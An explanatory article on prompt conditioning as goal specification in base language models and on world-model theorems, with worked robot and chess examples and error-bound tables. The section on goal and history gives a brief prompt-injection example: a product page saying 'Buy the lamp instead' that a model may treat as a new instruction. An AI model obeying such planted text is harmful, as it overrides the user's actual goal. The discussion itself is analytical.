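# Prompt conditioning as goal specification in pretrained language models

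## What does it mean to give a language model a goal through its prompt?

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues. The text that a user supplies for it to continue is the prompt. Prompt conditioning means changing the model's behavior by changing the prompt, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay the same.

The same language model can perform different tasks depending on its prompt, without being retrained. For example, one prompt might list a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and end with a new English sentence and an equals sign. The most likely continuation is a French sentence, so the model translates. A second prompt might be a news article followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that people put before a short summary, and the model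 writes a summary. A third might be the record of a chess game in standard notation, with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, that breaks off after a few moves. The model continues it with a chess move.

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, tried the first two prompts on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, used the third on a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. We can naturally describe these prompts as giving a model different goals, but whether this is literally true depends on what the model computes and what we mean by a goal.

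### Next-token prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages break into more tokens. For example, in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

The model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the words "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

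Training compares those probabilities with real text. For each token the loss is −log p(next token | preceding text), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text went on with "all", the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 0.82; if it went on with "that", about 2.53. The loss for a text of N tokens is the average:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

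Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss L over a very large body of text. When the same opening occurs many times with different continuations, the network learns the distribution of those continuations (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth et al., 2024, *Large Language Models*). If 70% of the players who reach a certain chess position blunder, the model with the lowest loss assigns the blunder a probability of 0.7. Predicting the text well therefore means playing well only to the extent that the people who produced the text played well.

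The training loss doesn't refer to any task. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Radford and colleagues argue that such text contains many examples of people performing tasks, so a good enough predictor will learn to perform them. Prompting then needs no extra mechanism. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and "A:", "Charles" is a probable next token and "Darwin" a probable one after that, because the training data contain many questions followed by answers.

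A network that has had only this training is a base model. The assistants most people use have also gone through post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An output might score highly because human raters prefer it or because a checker finds its answer correct.

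Reinforcement learning selects directly for success. If a post-trained model is good at reaching goals, that later training may be the reason, so the case tells us little about what prompts can draw out of a pure next-token predictor. Some of the best-known demonstrations have this problem, including Carlini's, which used the instruction-tuned model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

### Three ways for a prompt to carry a goal

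The simplest way to give a language model a goal is to describe the task, as in "Translate French to English" or a request to rephrase a paragraph for a seven-year-old. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) point out in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that such a prompt names the task without explaining how to do it. The user hopes that the model can already do it.

A prompt can instead contain worked examples, like the pairs of English and French sentences above. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) defines in-context learning as performing a task after seeing a few inputs with their outputs. In a wider sense, the term covers any task that a model performs from material in the prompt, including descriptions, without a change to its weights. Examples are useful when the desired format is unusual or hard to describe, but they can also mislead the model. Reynolds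 and McDonell found that GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, sometimes treated a single example as an earlier part of the same story and included some of its content in the answer.

The remaining way is framing, in which the prompt sets up a document whose next part a successful or expert author would write. Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompt introduces a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase". The chess header works similarly. It gives two famous names with ratings of 2900 and 2800, at or above the top of the human scale, so a reader would expect strong moves to follow even though the header contains no instruction to play well.

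Framing a prompt as a familiar situation can work better than describing the desired behaviour, according to people experienced with base models. Reynolds and McDonell give the example of a user who wants thorough, simple explanations and wants to be told about their own mistakes. If the prompt asks for exactly that, the model may produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker gets more and more exasperated. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and Reynolds and McDonell expect the model to keep to them more reliably. This is their observation from practice, and they did not measure it.

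It is also hard to know how much a frame affects a model's output. Carlini thought that the ratings in his header mattered little, but said he had not run the comparison. He may be right because of the training data. Willison (2024) quotes a statement by OpenAI that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player. The statement does not cover the model that Carlini used, but if the same filter applied to it, any game record would have led the model to predict competent play, even without the header.

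In practice people mix these methods. The translator prompt names the task as well as the expert, and a half-finished chess game is also a run of examples. All of the methods give the goal as text, in the same string as the material to be worked on. Radford and colleagues write that a system for one task estimates p(output | input), while a system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task). Since ordinary language can express the task, a language model can take the task and the input together as one sequence.

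### Policies, transitions and world models

That formula closely resembles a goal-conditioned policy from reinforcement learning. A small example will help explain the vocabulary. It simplifies one from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) and uses invented numbers.

A maintenance robot stands in front of a broken machine. It can replace a fuse, which gets the machine running 70% of the time, or go to the office, where it finds an engineer 90% of the time. The robot's environment consists of the possible states (machine broken, machine running, robot next to an engineer), the actions open to the robot, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A transition is a move from one state to the next after an action, together with its probability. For example, replacing the fuse leads from "machine broken" to "machine running" with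 probability 0.7.

A world model here is an approximation of those transition probabilities. A robot that estimated them as 0.68 and 0.93 would have quite a good one.

A goal-conditioned policy is a rule that takes the history so far and a stated goal and returns an action. A good policy replaces the fuse if the goal is a running machine, and goes to the office if the goal is for an engineer to hear about the fault. If either result will do, going to the office is better, but only because it succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.7 for replacing the fuse. A policy that makes such choices correctly across many goals must therefore reflect, somewhere, which transitions are more likely than others.

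People also use "world model" for something weaker. Carlini writes that the chess model must be maintaining a "world model" of the board, by which he mainly means an internal record of where the pieces are. Richens and colleagues distinguish the two senses. For example, a robot may track its own location exactly but be unable to predict what replacing the fuse will do.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. A language model computes p(next token | preceding text). If the preceding text contains the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the next few tokens spell out an action, then the model's computation has the same form as the policy, with the prompt supplying the goal.

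### The question

A world-model theorem is a proof that any agent meeting some standard of competence across goals encodes a world model in its policy. Richens and colleagues prove one for agents that can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. Their proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, which raises the question of whether such theorems apply to a base language model, since it seems to have a great many goals, one for each possible prompt.

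If prompts do specify goals, then a sufficiently capable base model must contain an approximation of how its environment responds to actions, and we could infer this from its behaviour without inspecting the network. Otherwise, the model may still contain such an approximation, but showing this would require other evidence. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without having accurately learned the consequences of actions, and that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions in unfamiliar situations or over long interactions.

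### Stating a goal, responding to it, achieving it

The phrase "a base model has many goals" can mean at least three things, and the argument goes wrong quickly if they run together.

Giving a language model a goal through its prompt can mean simply stating the goal in the prompt. In this sense, people can give any model any goal they can put into words, which is a fact about language and shows almost nothing about the model. For example, anyone can type "prove the Riemann hypothesis" into a model that outputs random letters.

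Giving a language model a goal through its prompt can mean that its output changes in a relevant way when the stated goal changes. Models sometimes fail to do even this. In one test in *ChessGPT* (2023), the prompt gave the moves of a chess game and asked for a step-by-step analysis. RedPajama, an openly available language model, produced three answers. Two repeated the moves, and the other tried to continue the game. This is not absurd as text prediction, since one list of moves can easily follow another, but the request for analysis had very little effect.

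Giving a model a goal through its prompt can also mean that the model reliably achieves the goal. A model can respond to a prompt without doing so, as GPT-2's summaries show. Radford and colleagues scored the summaries by their overlap with reference summaries. The average score was 21.4 with "TL;DR:" after the article and 15.0 without it, so the model clearly responded to the cue. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. GPT-2's output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 is small and old, and its scores are no guide to present models.

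In chess, it is also hard to say what the goal was. Carlini gave his model the usual header naming elite players, followed by the first moves of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. The model, playing Black, brought its own king out too, which is one of the worst replies. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are usually not playing in earnest and that their opponents tend to copy them. He concludes that the model was only continuing the text in a likely way and was never playing to win.

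That seems right, but it is less clear that the model failed at its goal. The header gives the game's result as a draw and contains no instruction to win. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) used the same header with the same model and scored it by how often it chose the move a human player had made, which was 53.7% of the time. By that measure, the model succeeds when it reproduces a human's blunder. More generally, Reynolds and McDonell note that a base model's output is spread over all the ways people might have continued the prompt, including many that the user did not have in mind. A prompt narrows that spread but may still leave several possible goals, so an outsider measuring whether the model achieved its goal must first decide which of them to count.

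The theorems require the last of the three meanings. They assume an agent that succeeds, across a set of goals, nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They also specify how near it must come and how many steps its goals must have. Neither a long list of prompts nor a visible reaction to each one shows that a model meets this standard. One impressive game does not show it either, because the standard applies to every goal in the set.

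## What do the world-model theorems require of an agent and its goals?

The theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, ICML 2025) applies only to agents that meet a precise standard in a precisely defined kind of environment. It implies nothing about a language model that falls outside these definitions, however capable the model is. The theorem holds the environment fixed and varies the goals. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), varied the environment instead and showed that an agent able to adapt to many such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

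### The environment

The environment is a controlled Markov process, meaning a set of states, actions and transition probabilities like those in the maintenance robot example. Reinforcement learning usually adds rewards, but Richens and colleagues leave them out because the agent's aims come from the goals that people state to it.

The environment must have finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions. The probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and action, and it must be "stationary", meaning that it doesn't change over time. The environment must also be "communicating", meaning that from any state, some sequence of actions has a nonzero probability of leading to any other state. It must be fully observed, so the agent always sees which state it is in.

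Suppose the maintenance robot from the earlier example also looks after a conveyor belt. The belt sometimes jams, and pressing reset frees it with probability 0.3 (another invented number). Under the assumptions above, the robot can try the reset any number of times, and each attempt has the same chance of working regardless of what happened before. If a failed reset could permanently burn out the motor, the environment would no longer be communicating, and the robot might never get another attempt. Requiring a communicating environment is a real restriction, since many actions outside a laboratory are hard to undo.

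### The goals

The simplest goal specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, each a state together with an action, and when one of them must occur. Richens and colleagues allow three times: "Now" (the current step), "Next" (one step later), and "Eventually" (any point in the future). They write the goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

These simple goals can form sequences. "Eventually be in the kitchen, then at the next step turn on the dishwasher" is a sequence of two sub-goals, so its depth is two. Sequences can also be joined by "or". If a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, its goal is "kitchen, then living room, then charger" or "living room, then kitchen, then charger". The depth of such a goal is the length of its longest sequence, which here is three.

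An agent cannot retry a failed step in a sequence. For example, the robot fails the goal "eventually press reset on a jammed belt, then at the next step have the belt running" if it presses reset and the belt stays jammed. If retries were allowed, the robot could keep pressing until the belt moved, and its chance of success would be 1 however unreliable the button was.

Each goal is also either met or not met, and the set excludes goals of permanently avoiding something, such as never entering a certain room.

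### The failure rate and the error bound

An agent meets the standard if, for every goal of depth n or less,

(chance that the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance).

Here δ is the failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent could achieve some goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. An agent is therefore not penalized for the difficulty of goals that no agent could reliably achieve.

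However, δ is also a worst case. If the agent always fails at one goal that a better agent would sometimes achieve, δ is 1, no matter how well the agent does on everything else.

Theorem 1 states that the policy of an agent meeting this standard determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. Some values of the bound:

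| Goal depth n | P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.3, δ = 0.5 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At depth 10 the guarantee is nearly worthless, because someone who knew nothing about the reset button and guessed 0.5 would be off by 0.2, which is within the bound of 0.23. By depth 200 the guarantee is good. Depth affects the bound more than the failure rate does here. Raising the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the bound by about a third, while going from depth 50 to depth 200 halves it.

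Estimating the probability of rare transitions requires much deeper goals. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 50 is twice the probability itself, so the estimate may not distinguish the transition from an impossible one. The bound falls to half the probability only at a depth of about 880.

### Reading a probability from the agent's first action

In the proof, an outsider wants to know how often the reset button works, but can only give the robot goals and observe its first action. The outsider gives it a goal that can be met in either of two ways: press a green button and then free the belt *at most* k times in the next ten attempts, or press a red button and then free it *more than* k times in the next ten. The green and red buttons have no effect on the belt. Since the robot can't press both first, its first press shows which option it is pursuing.

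After that first press, the best plan is the same in both halves. The robot goes back to the jammed belt, presses reset, waits for another jam if the belt starts, and repeats this until it has made ten attempts. It can always get back, because the environment is communicating and "Eventually" sets no deadline. Nothing the robot does on the way changes the odds that an attempt succeeds. So the number of successes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time.

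The outsider now asks about k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | A perfect robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | green |

The robot switches from red to green at k = 3, the median number of successes in ten attempts, so the outsider estimates that the button works with probability 3/10. If the button worked 60% of the time, the robot would have switched at k = 6.

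An imperfect robot may press the wrong button, but only when the two halves are nearly as good as each other. With δ = 0.1, it may choose the worse half only if that half's chance is at least 90% of the better one's. No row in the table comes that close, so this robot must make the same choices as a perfect one. With δ = 0.5, it may press either button at k = 2 and at k = 3, so the first green press could come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

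The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let N be the number of attempts and p the true probability. The number of successes has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). At the point where the agent switches, neither half can be much less likely than the other. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then implies that the switch lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of Np. Dividing by N bounds the error in the estimate of p. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for pressing reset and one for the result, and the first button press adds another, so the depth is n = 2N + 1. Substituting for N gives the formula in Theorem 1. When δ is small and n is large, a finer calculation shows that the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term of order 1/n.

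The outsider never needs to let the robot carry out any of these plans. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans for safety. But the outsider would need an independent reason to think the agent meets the standard. The outsider could test this by watching the robot attempt the goals, but that would show how often the button works anyway. The theorem therefore seems more convincing as an argument that the information must be in the agent than as a method of extracting it.

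### How many goals the proof uses

Taken literally, Theorem 1 assumes competence at every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n.

The proof uses almost none of these goals. To find one transition probability, the outsider needs only the goals about that transition, one for each threshold k, so N attempts require about N goals. Even if the robot failed at every other goal, its choices on these would still show how often the reset works.

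To recover the whole environment, the outsider repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), which proves a version for average rather than worst-case performance, puts the total number of goals on the order of n × |A| × |S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. At 25 attempts each, the outsider needs about 50,000 goals, a tiny fraction of all the goals of depth 51.

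This makes the theorem stronger, because it needs a less capable agent. It also shows that the result depends on the agent's goal coverage, meaning the set of transitions that affect whether it achieves its goals. From goals that depend only on the reset button, the outsider can learn how reliable the button is, but nothing about the fuse or the rest of the factory, even if a thousand more such goals are added.

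The goals in the proof are also strange. Nobody would normally ask a robot to free a belt more than three times in ten attempts but not care how long it took. A LessWrong post, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about ...*, examines the more usual case of an agent that maximises a reward attached to states. It considers how much someone who knows nothing about the environment learns from being told which policy is best.

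Each possible policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best gives log₂(number of policies) bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that choose an action from the current state alone, which gives about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, so perfect performance at one ordinary goal reveals very little about most of them. The proof gets a stronger result by giving the same agent many different goals.

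### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if all its goals concern only the next state. Their Theorem 2 shows that even a perfect myopic agent need not encode any transition probability, however many goals it has.

This is because a myopic agent only has to rank its actions. If its goal is for the belt to be running at the next step, it should take whichever action is most likely to achieve that. If it presses reset, we can infer that reset is at least as likely to work as any other action, but we can't tell whether it works three times in ten or three times in a thousand.

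To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which every action in a given state has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so whatever a myopic agent does is optimal, and its behaviour is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

This may look like a trick that depends on ties, but a small change removes them. Take any environment and a myopic agent that is perfect in it. Now build a second environment where, 99% of the time, the next state comes from a fixed distribution that ignores the action, and 1% of the time from the original environment. The chances of each outcome have changed, but the order of the actions has not, so the same choices are still the best ones. The fixed distribution can be anything, so the reset could now work almost always or almost never, and the agent would behave in exactly the same way. (The older good regulator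 theorem, the claim that every good controller must be a model of what it controls, has a similar weakness, since, as Nayebi points out, a constant policy can be enough for immediate control.)

A goal with several steps can require an agent to choose between a single event and a series of others. To choose well between one success and three failures in a row, the agent needs to respond to how likely a success is, and a ranking of its actions doesn't contain that information.

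### Goals with only two alternatives

Cifuentes uses comparisons of this kind to simplify the goals in the proof. Each original goal combines many alternative sequences of sub-goals, joined by "or". For example, "at most three successes in ten attempts" covers 176 different orders of success and failure, and the rival half of the goal covers the other 848. Cifuentes calls the number of alternatives the width of a goal and shows that goals of width two are enough.

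In his construction, the first alternative is that the transition happens on each of the next r visits, and the second is that it fails on each of the next s visits. As before, each alternative starts with a different marker action. If the transition has probability p, the best possible chances of achieving the first and second alternatives are pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ, respectively.

Take a perfect agent, p = 0.3 and r = 1. The agent then chooses between a success on the next visit, which has a chance of 0.3, and s failures in a row:

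| s | Chance of s failures in a row | The agent goes for | The outsider concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | failures | p is at most 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.49 | failures | p is at most 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.34 | failures | p is at most 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.24 | success | p is at least 0.276 |

The limits in the last column come from solving p = (1 − p)ˢ. After four goals, p is known to lie between about 0.276 and 0.318, and the deepest of those goals has nine sub-goals. For a perfect agent at depth nine, the general formula in Theorem 1 guarantees only that the error is at most 0.23.

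Longer runs narrow the interval further. If the next goal offers a choice between two successes in a row and seven failures in a row, the chances are 0.090 and 0.082. The agent chooses the successes, so the outsider can raise the lower limit to about 0.295.

The construction also tolerates some error. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to make the same four choices in the table, because none of the comparisons is close enough for it to choose the worse alternative. The outsider's interval widens slightly, to between 0.264 and 0.332, because an agent with that failure rate is allowed some mistakes.

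Cifuentes shows that, in general, the error falls in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 1. For imperfect agents, he assumes a failure rate δ below one half and uses goals about three times as deep. He thinks the restriction on δ only simplifies the proof and could probably be removed.

Each of the four goals fits in one sentence, so a person could plausibly type one as a prompt, such as "either succeed on the next try, or fail on the next three". A person would be unlikely to list 1,024 alternatives, but could say "more than three times in ten", which is short in English and long only in the formal language. The gain for language models may therefore be smaller than the formal comparison suggests.

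### Agents that act at random

Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to stochastic agents, which may choose randomly among their actions. This is relevant to language models because they usually generate text by sampling from a probability distribution. For these agents, the outsider looks at how likely each first action is and finds the point where the agent switches from favouring "more than k" to favouring "at most k".

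The extension requires a failure rate below one half. To see why, consider an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two halves of the goal, then pursues the chosen half as well as possible. The chances of the two halves add up to 1, so this agent succeeds half the time, whatever p is. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so the agent always achieves at least half of it, and its failure rate is at most one half. But it tosses the same coin at every k, so p cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

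When δ is below one half, the agent must favour the likelier half whenever the two halves' chances differ enough. At δ = 0.2, for example, it must do so once the likelier half's chance exceeds 0.625.

The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 51, Cifuentes's formula gives a maximum error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.10 from Theorem 1. Raising δ to 0.4 increases Cifuentes's figure to 0.26. Cifuentes finds the weaker guarantee unsurprising, since randomness often lets a procedure work with less understanding of the problem. His example is testing for prime numbers, where the well-known randomised test relies on simpler mathematics than the deterministic one.

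Cifuentes's proof for two-alternative goals covers only deterministic agents, and his proof for stochastic agents goes back to goals with many alternatives. To apply the two-alternative result to a language model, one could make the model deterministic by always taking its most probable token. He also drops the assumption that the agent can see the true state, although his goals still refer to that state.

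### The 2025 experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a recovery procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then gave the agents goals of various depths and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' first actions. They used a simplified procedure, whose goals resemble Cifuentes's runs of successes and failures.

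The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, no matter how much they were trained, so δ was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee.

The procedure still worked well. With goals of up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Richens and colleagues also worked out the goal depth n at which an agent's average failure rate reached a fixed level. The average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), so agents that could handle goals four times as deep gave estimates with about half the error. The bound in Theorem 1 shrinks at the same rate.

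Asking the same agent deeper questions reduced the error only up to a point. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agent's own mistakes about the environment, which further questions could not remove because the outsider learns only what the agent's choices reflect.

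This suggests that a few total failures need not prevent recovery of the world model if the agent is good on average. That is encouraging for applying the theorem to real systems, which are bound to fail completely at something.

But Richens and colleagues built these agents with a world model, so the experiment is not evidence that agents need one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. When it received a goal with two alternatives, it used its estimates to calculate which was more likely and took the matching first action. The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' actions, so recovering the estimates was a real achievement. It shows that an outsider can extract a world model from an agent that has one, but the claim that every sufficiently competent agent must have one rests on the proof alone. Testing agents trained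 without any explicit model would have been more informative.

### What it means for a policy to encode a model

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues shows that the policy determines the transition probabilities to within some error. It does not show that the agent uses them to plan, or that it knows them in any deeper sense. In a neural network the policy is a function of the network's internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in the network, but the proof works from behaviour alone and does not show where the information is or what form it takes.

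In the extreme case, an agent could be just a lookup table that lists the correct first action for each goal. For the four goals in Cifuentes's construction, the entries would be failures, failures, failures, success. Anyone who trusted those entries could infer that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. By the theorem's standard, the table therefore contains a rough model of that transition, even though no entry contains a probability and the table does no planning.

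A table that covered every goal and every history would be impossibly large. A network of limited size that met the standard would probably have to store the same information more compactly, perhaps in something researchers would recognise as a model. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about how networks learn, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

The converse of the theorem is also false. An agent can have an excellent model of its environment and still fail the standard, because it plans badly or because it isn't trying to achieve the goal. Base models may well fail for the second reason. A chess model that predicts human moves, including blunders, will often lose when its prompt calls for a win. Its failure rate would be high, but it might still represent the consequences of those blunders accurately.

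## What are the environment, the actions and the goals when the agent is a text predictor?

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that acts in an environment, but a base model only outputs probabilities for the next token. Before anyone can apply the theorem to it, they have to decide what counts as a state, an action and a goal. There are at least three ways to do this:

| | The text is the environment | The prompt describes a small world | Tools connect the model to the outside world |
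|---|---|---|---|
| State | all the tokens so far | for example, the robot's cell in a grid | the condition of a website, file system or machine |
| Action | one token | a move, written in a few tokens | a command, written in a few tokens |
| Transition | the token joins the end of the text | the rules of the grid | whatever the site or machine does |
| History | already contained in the state | moves and positions so far | commands and replies so far |
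| Goal | part of the state | a sentence in the prompt | a sentence in the prompt |

### The text as the environment

*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) uses the first scheme to argue that language models are a special case of world models. Researchers also use it to apply reinforcement learning to language models. The version in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds a final state, which the process enters when the model outputs an end-of-sequence token and then never leaves.

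This environment is not communicating, because the agent can't return to an earlier state. If the text is "The belt is" and the model adds "jammed", no later token can remove the word. In the proof of Theorem 1, the agent repeats an attempt by returning to the same state many times, but here it can visit each state only once. The number of states is also infinite, because Dubois sets no limit on the length of a text.

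Real models can read only a limited number of tokens at a time, called the context window, which makes the scheme partly workable. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that the number of states is then finite. Texts shorter than the window still never recur, but once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. Suppose there are only two tokens, 0 and 1, and the window holds three. From 011, the model can write 0, 1 and 1, passing through 110 and 101, and return to 011. Any full window can lead to any other in this way, so the theorem could apply to full windows.

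Its conclusion would be trivial, though. Adding a token always has the same result, so every transition has a probability of 0 or 1. The error bound in Theorem 1 contains the factor P(1 − P), which is then zero, so a competent agent's policy would determine the transitions exactly. But the transitions only specify that adding a token, such as "jammed", produces a text ending in that token, which we already knew.

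Dubois accepts that this transition is trivial and that everything interesting is in the policy. As evidence that language models contain richer world models, he cites a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, whose internal activity encodes the board with over 99% accuracy. But in his formal scheme the state is the text, not the board. The Othello result fits better with the scheme in which the text describes a small world, and it shows only that the network tracks the current position, which is the weaker sense of "world model".

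The environment could instead be the way people continue texts. Zekri and colleagues define a table of the true probabilities of each continuation, which a language model tries to approximate. For GPT-3, the table would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, compared with about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Learning it would be remarkable, but if human writers supply each next token, the model has no actions to choose and is therefore a forecaster rather than an agent in the theorem's sense.

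### A small world described in the prompt

A prompt can describe a robot on a grid, give its starting cell and ask the model to move it to another cell. A program reads each move the model writes, applies the rules and adds the new position to the text. If the robot moves right and then left, it returns to its starting cell, even though the text is longer. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) separates text from state in the same way, by grouping all the token sequences that lead to the same state of a finite automaton (a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them).

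A grid can therefore meet the theorem's assumptions. Some games, such as chess, violate them because no sequence of moves leads back to a position from before a capture.

The program is essential because without it the model would write both its actions and their results, so it could free a jammed belt just by writing that the belt had started.

With a suitable world and a program to run it, the theorem applies, but it does not show where the model got its information. If the prompt says that the reset button works 30% of the time, the model can take the number from there. An outsider who recovers 0.3 from the model's choices has learned that it can read the prompt and do the arithmetic. That ability is different from knowledge of conveyor belts learned in pretraining. A test of that knowledge would have to leave the number out of the prompt. The model could not find the number by experiment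 either, because the outsider reads its first action, before it has tried anything.

Counting each possible prompt as another goal is also a problem, because the theorem requires many goals in one environment. A prompt about a grid, another about a chess game and a third about a broken machine describe three environments, and we can't infer the transitions in one from success in another. A proper test must keep the description of the world fixed and change only the sentence that states the goal.

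### The outside world, reached through tools

When a model writes commands that a program carries out on a website or a computer, the transitions depend on how that website or computer actually behaves. This is the most interesting case, and the assumptions fit it worst.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the results of actions. They point out that text usually leaves out part of the state. For instance, a description of a room may not mention what is in a closed drawer. Some actions are irreversible. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the episode ends when the agent checks out. A simulator could let the agent restart, but a real shop would still send the goods. Real websites also change over time, so their transition probabilities are not stationary.

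A further difficulty is that no real agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, respond by giving a separate guarantee for each transition. If an agent has a failure rate δ below one half on a set of goals that depend on just one transition, the error in the estimate of that transition's probability P is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

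With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.10 from Theorem 1. Deeper goals help only up to a point, because the second term stays at 0.026 for any n.

Certifying one transition at a time is a much more realistic standard for a language model. However, Lu and colleagues' procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices agree with it, so the tester must already know that probability. They also still assume that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption may not hold in one of their own examples of a critical step, submitting a checkout form, because an agent may be unable to undo it.

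### Goal and history in one stream

The outsider in the proof compares an agent's choices under different goals while keeping the history fixed. If the text is the environment, this comparison is impossible, because changing the goal in the prompt also changes the state.

In the other two schemes the comparison is possible, but the model has to infer which part of the string is the goal. Suppose the goal is to buy a kettle and a product page contains the sentence "Buy the lamp instead". The theorem treats that sentence as an observation, which should leave the goal unchanged, but the model receives it as more text and may treat it as a new instruction.

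A model's actions can also depend on how the goal is worded. "Free the belt more than three times in ten attempts" and "free it at least four times in ten attempts" are the same goal. If a model presses the green button for one and the red button for the other, its policy is not a function of the goal. A tester can use only one wording, but the result then holds only for that wording.

The goal may even disappear from the context window if it is at the start of the text and a full window drops its oldest tokens first. With a window of 8,000 tokens and 40 tokens per step, that would happen after about 200 steps. An agent may need longer than that, since "eventually" sets no deadline. Developers can solve this by having a program repeat the goal, but the agent that meets the standard is then the model together with that program.

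### Is a next-token predictor a myopic agent?

Richens and colleagues define myopia by the goals an agent can achieve. Training scores a base model on one token at a time, but that does not by itself make the model one of the myopic agents of Theorem 2, whose behaviour need not reveal any transition probabilities.

Training on a one-step loss can produce an agent that succeeds at deep goals. Suppose the training text is a set of records of the perfect robot from the earlier example. Each record contains a goal, followed by the button the robot pressed and the results of ten attempts to free the belt. The robot always presses red when the choice is between at most two successes and more than two, and green when it is between at most three and more than three. A model with the lowest possible next-token loss will predict "red" after the first goal and "green" after the second. Each prediction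 is a single token, but it is the right choice only because of what is likely to happen over the ten attempts. If the model also copies the rest of the robot's behaviour, it will succeed at goals of depth 21.

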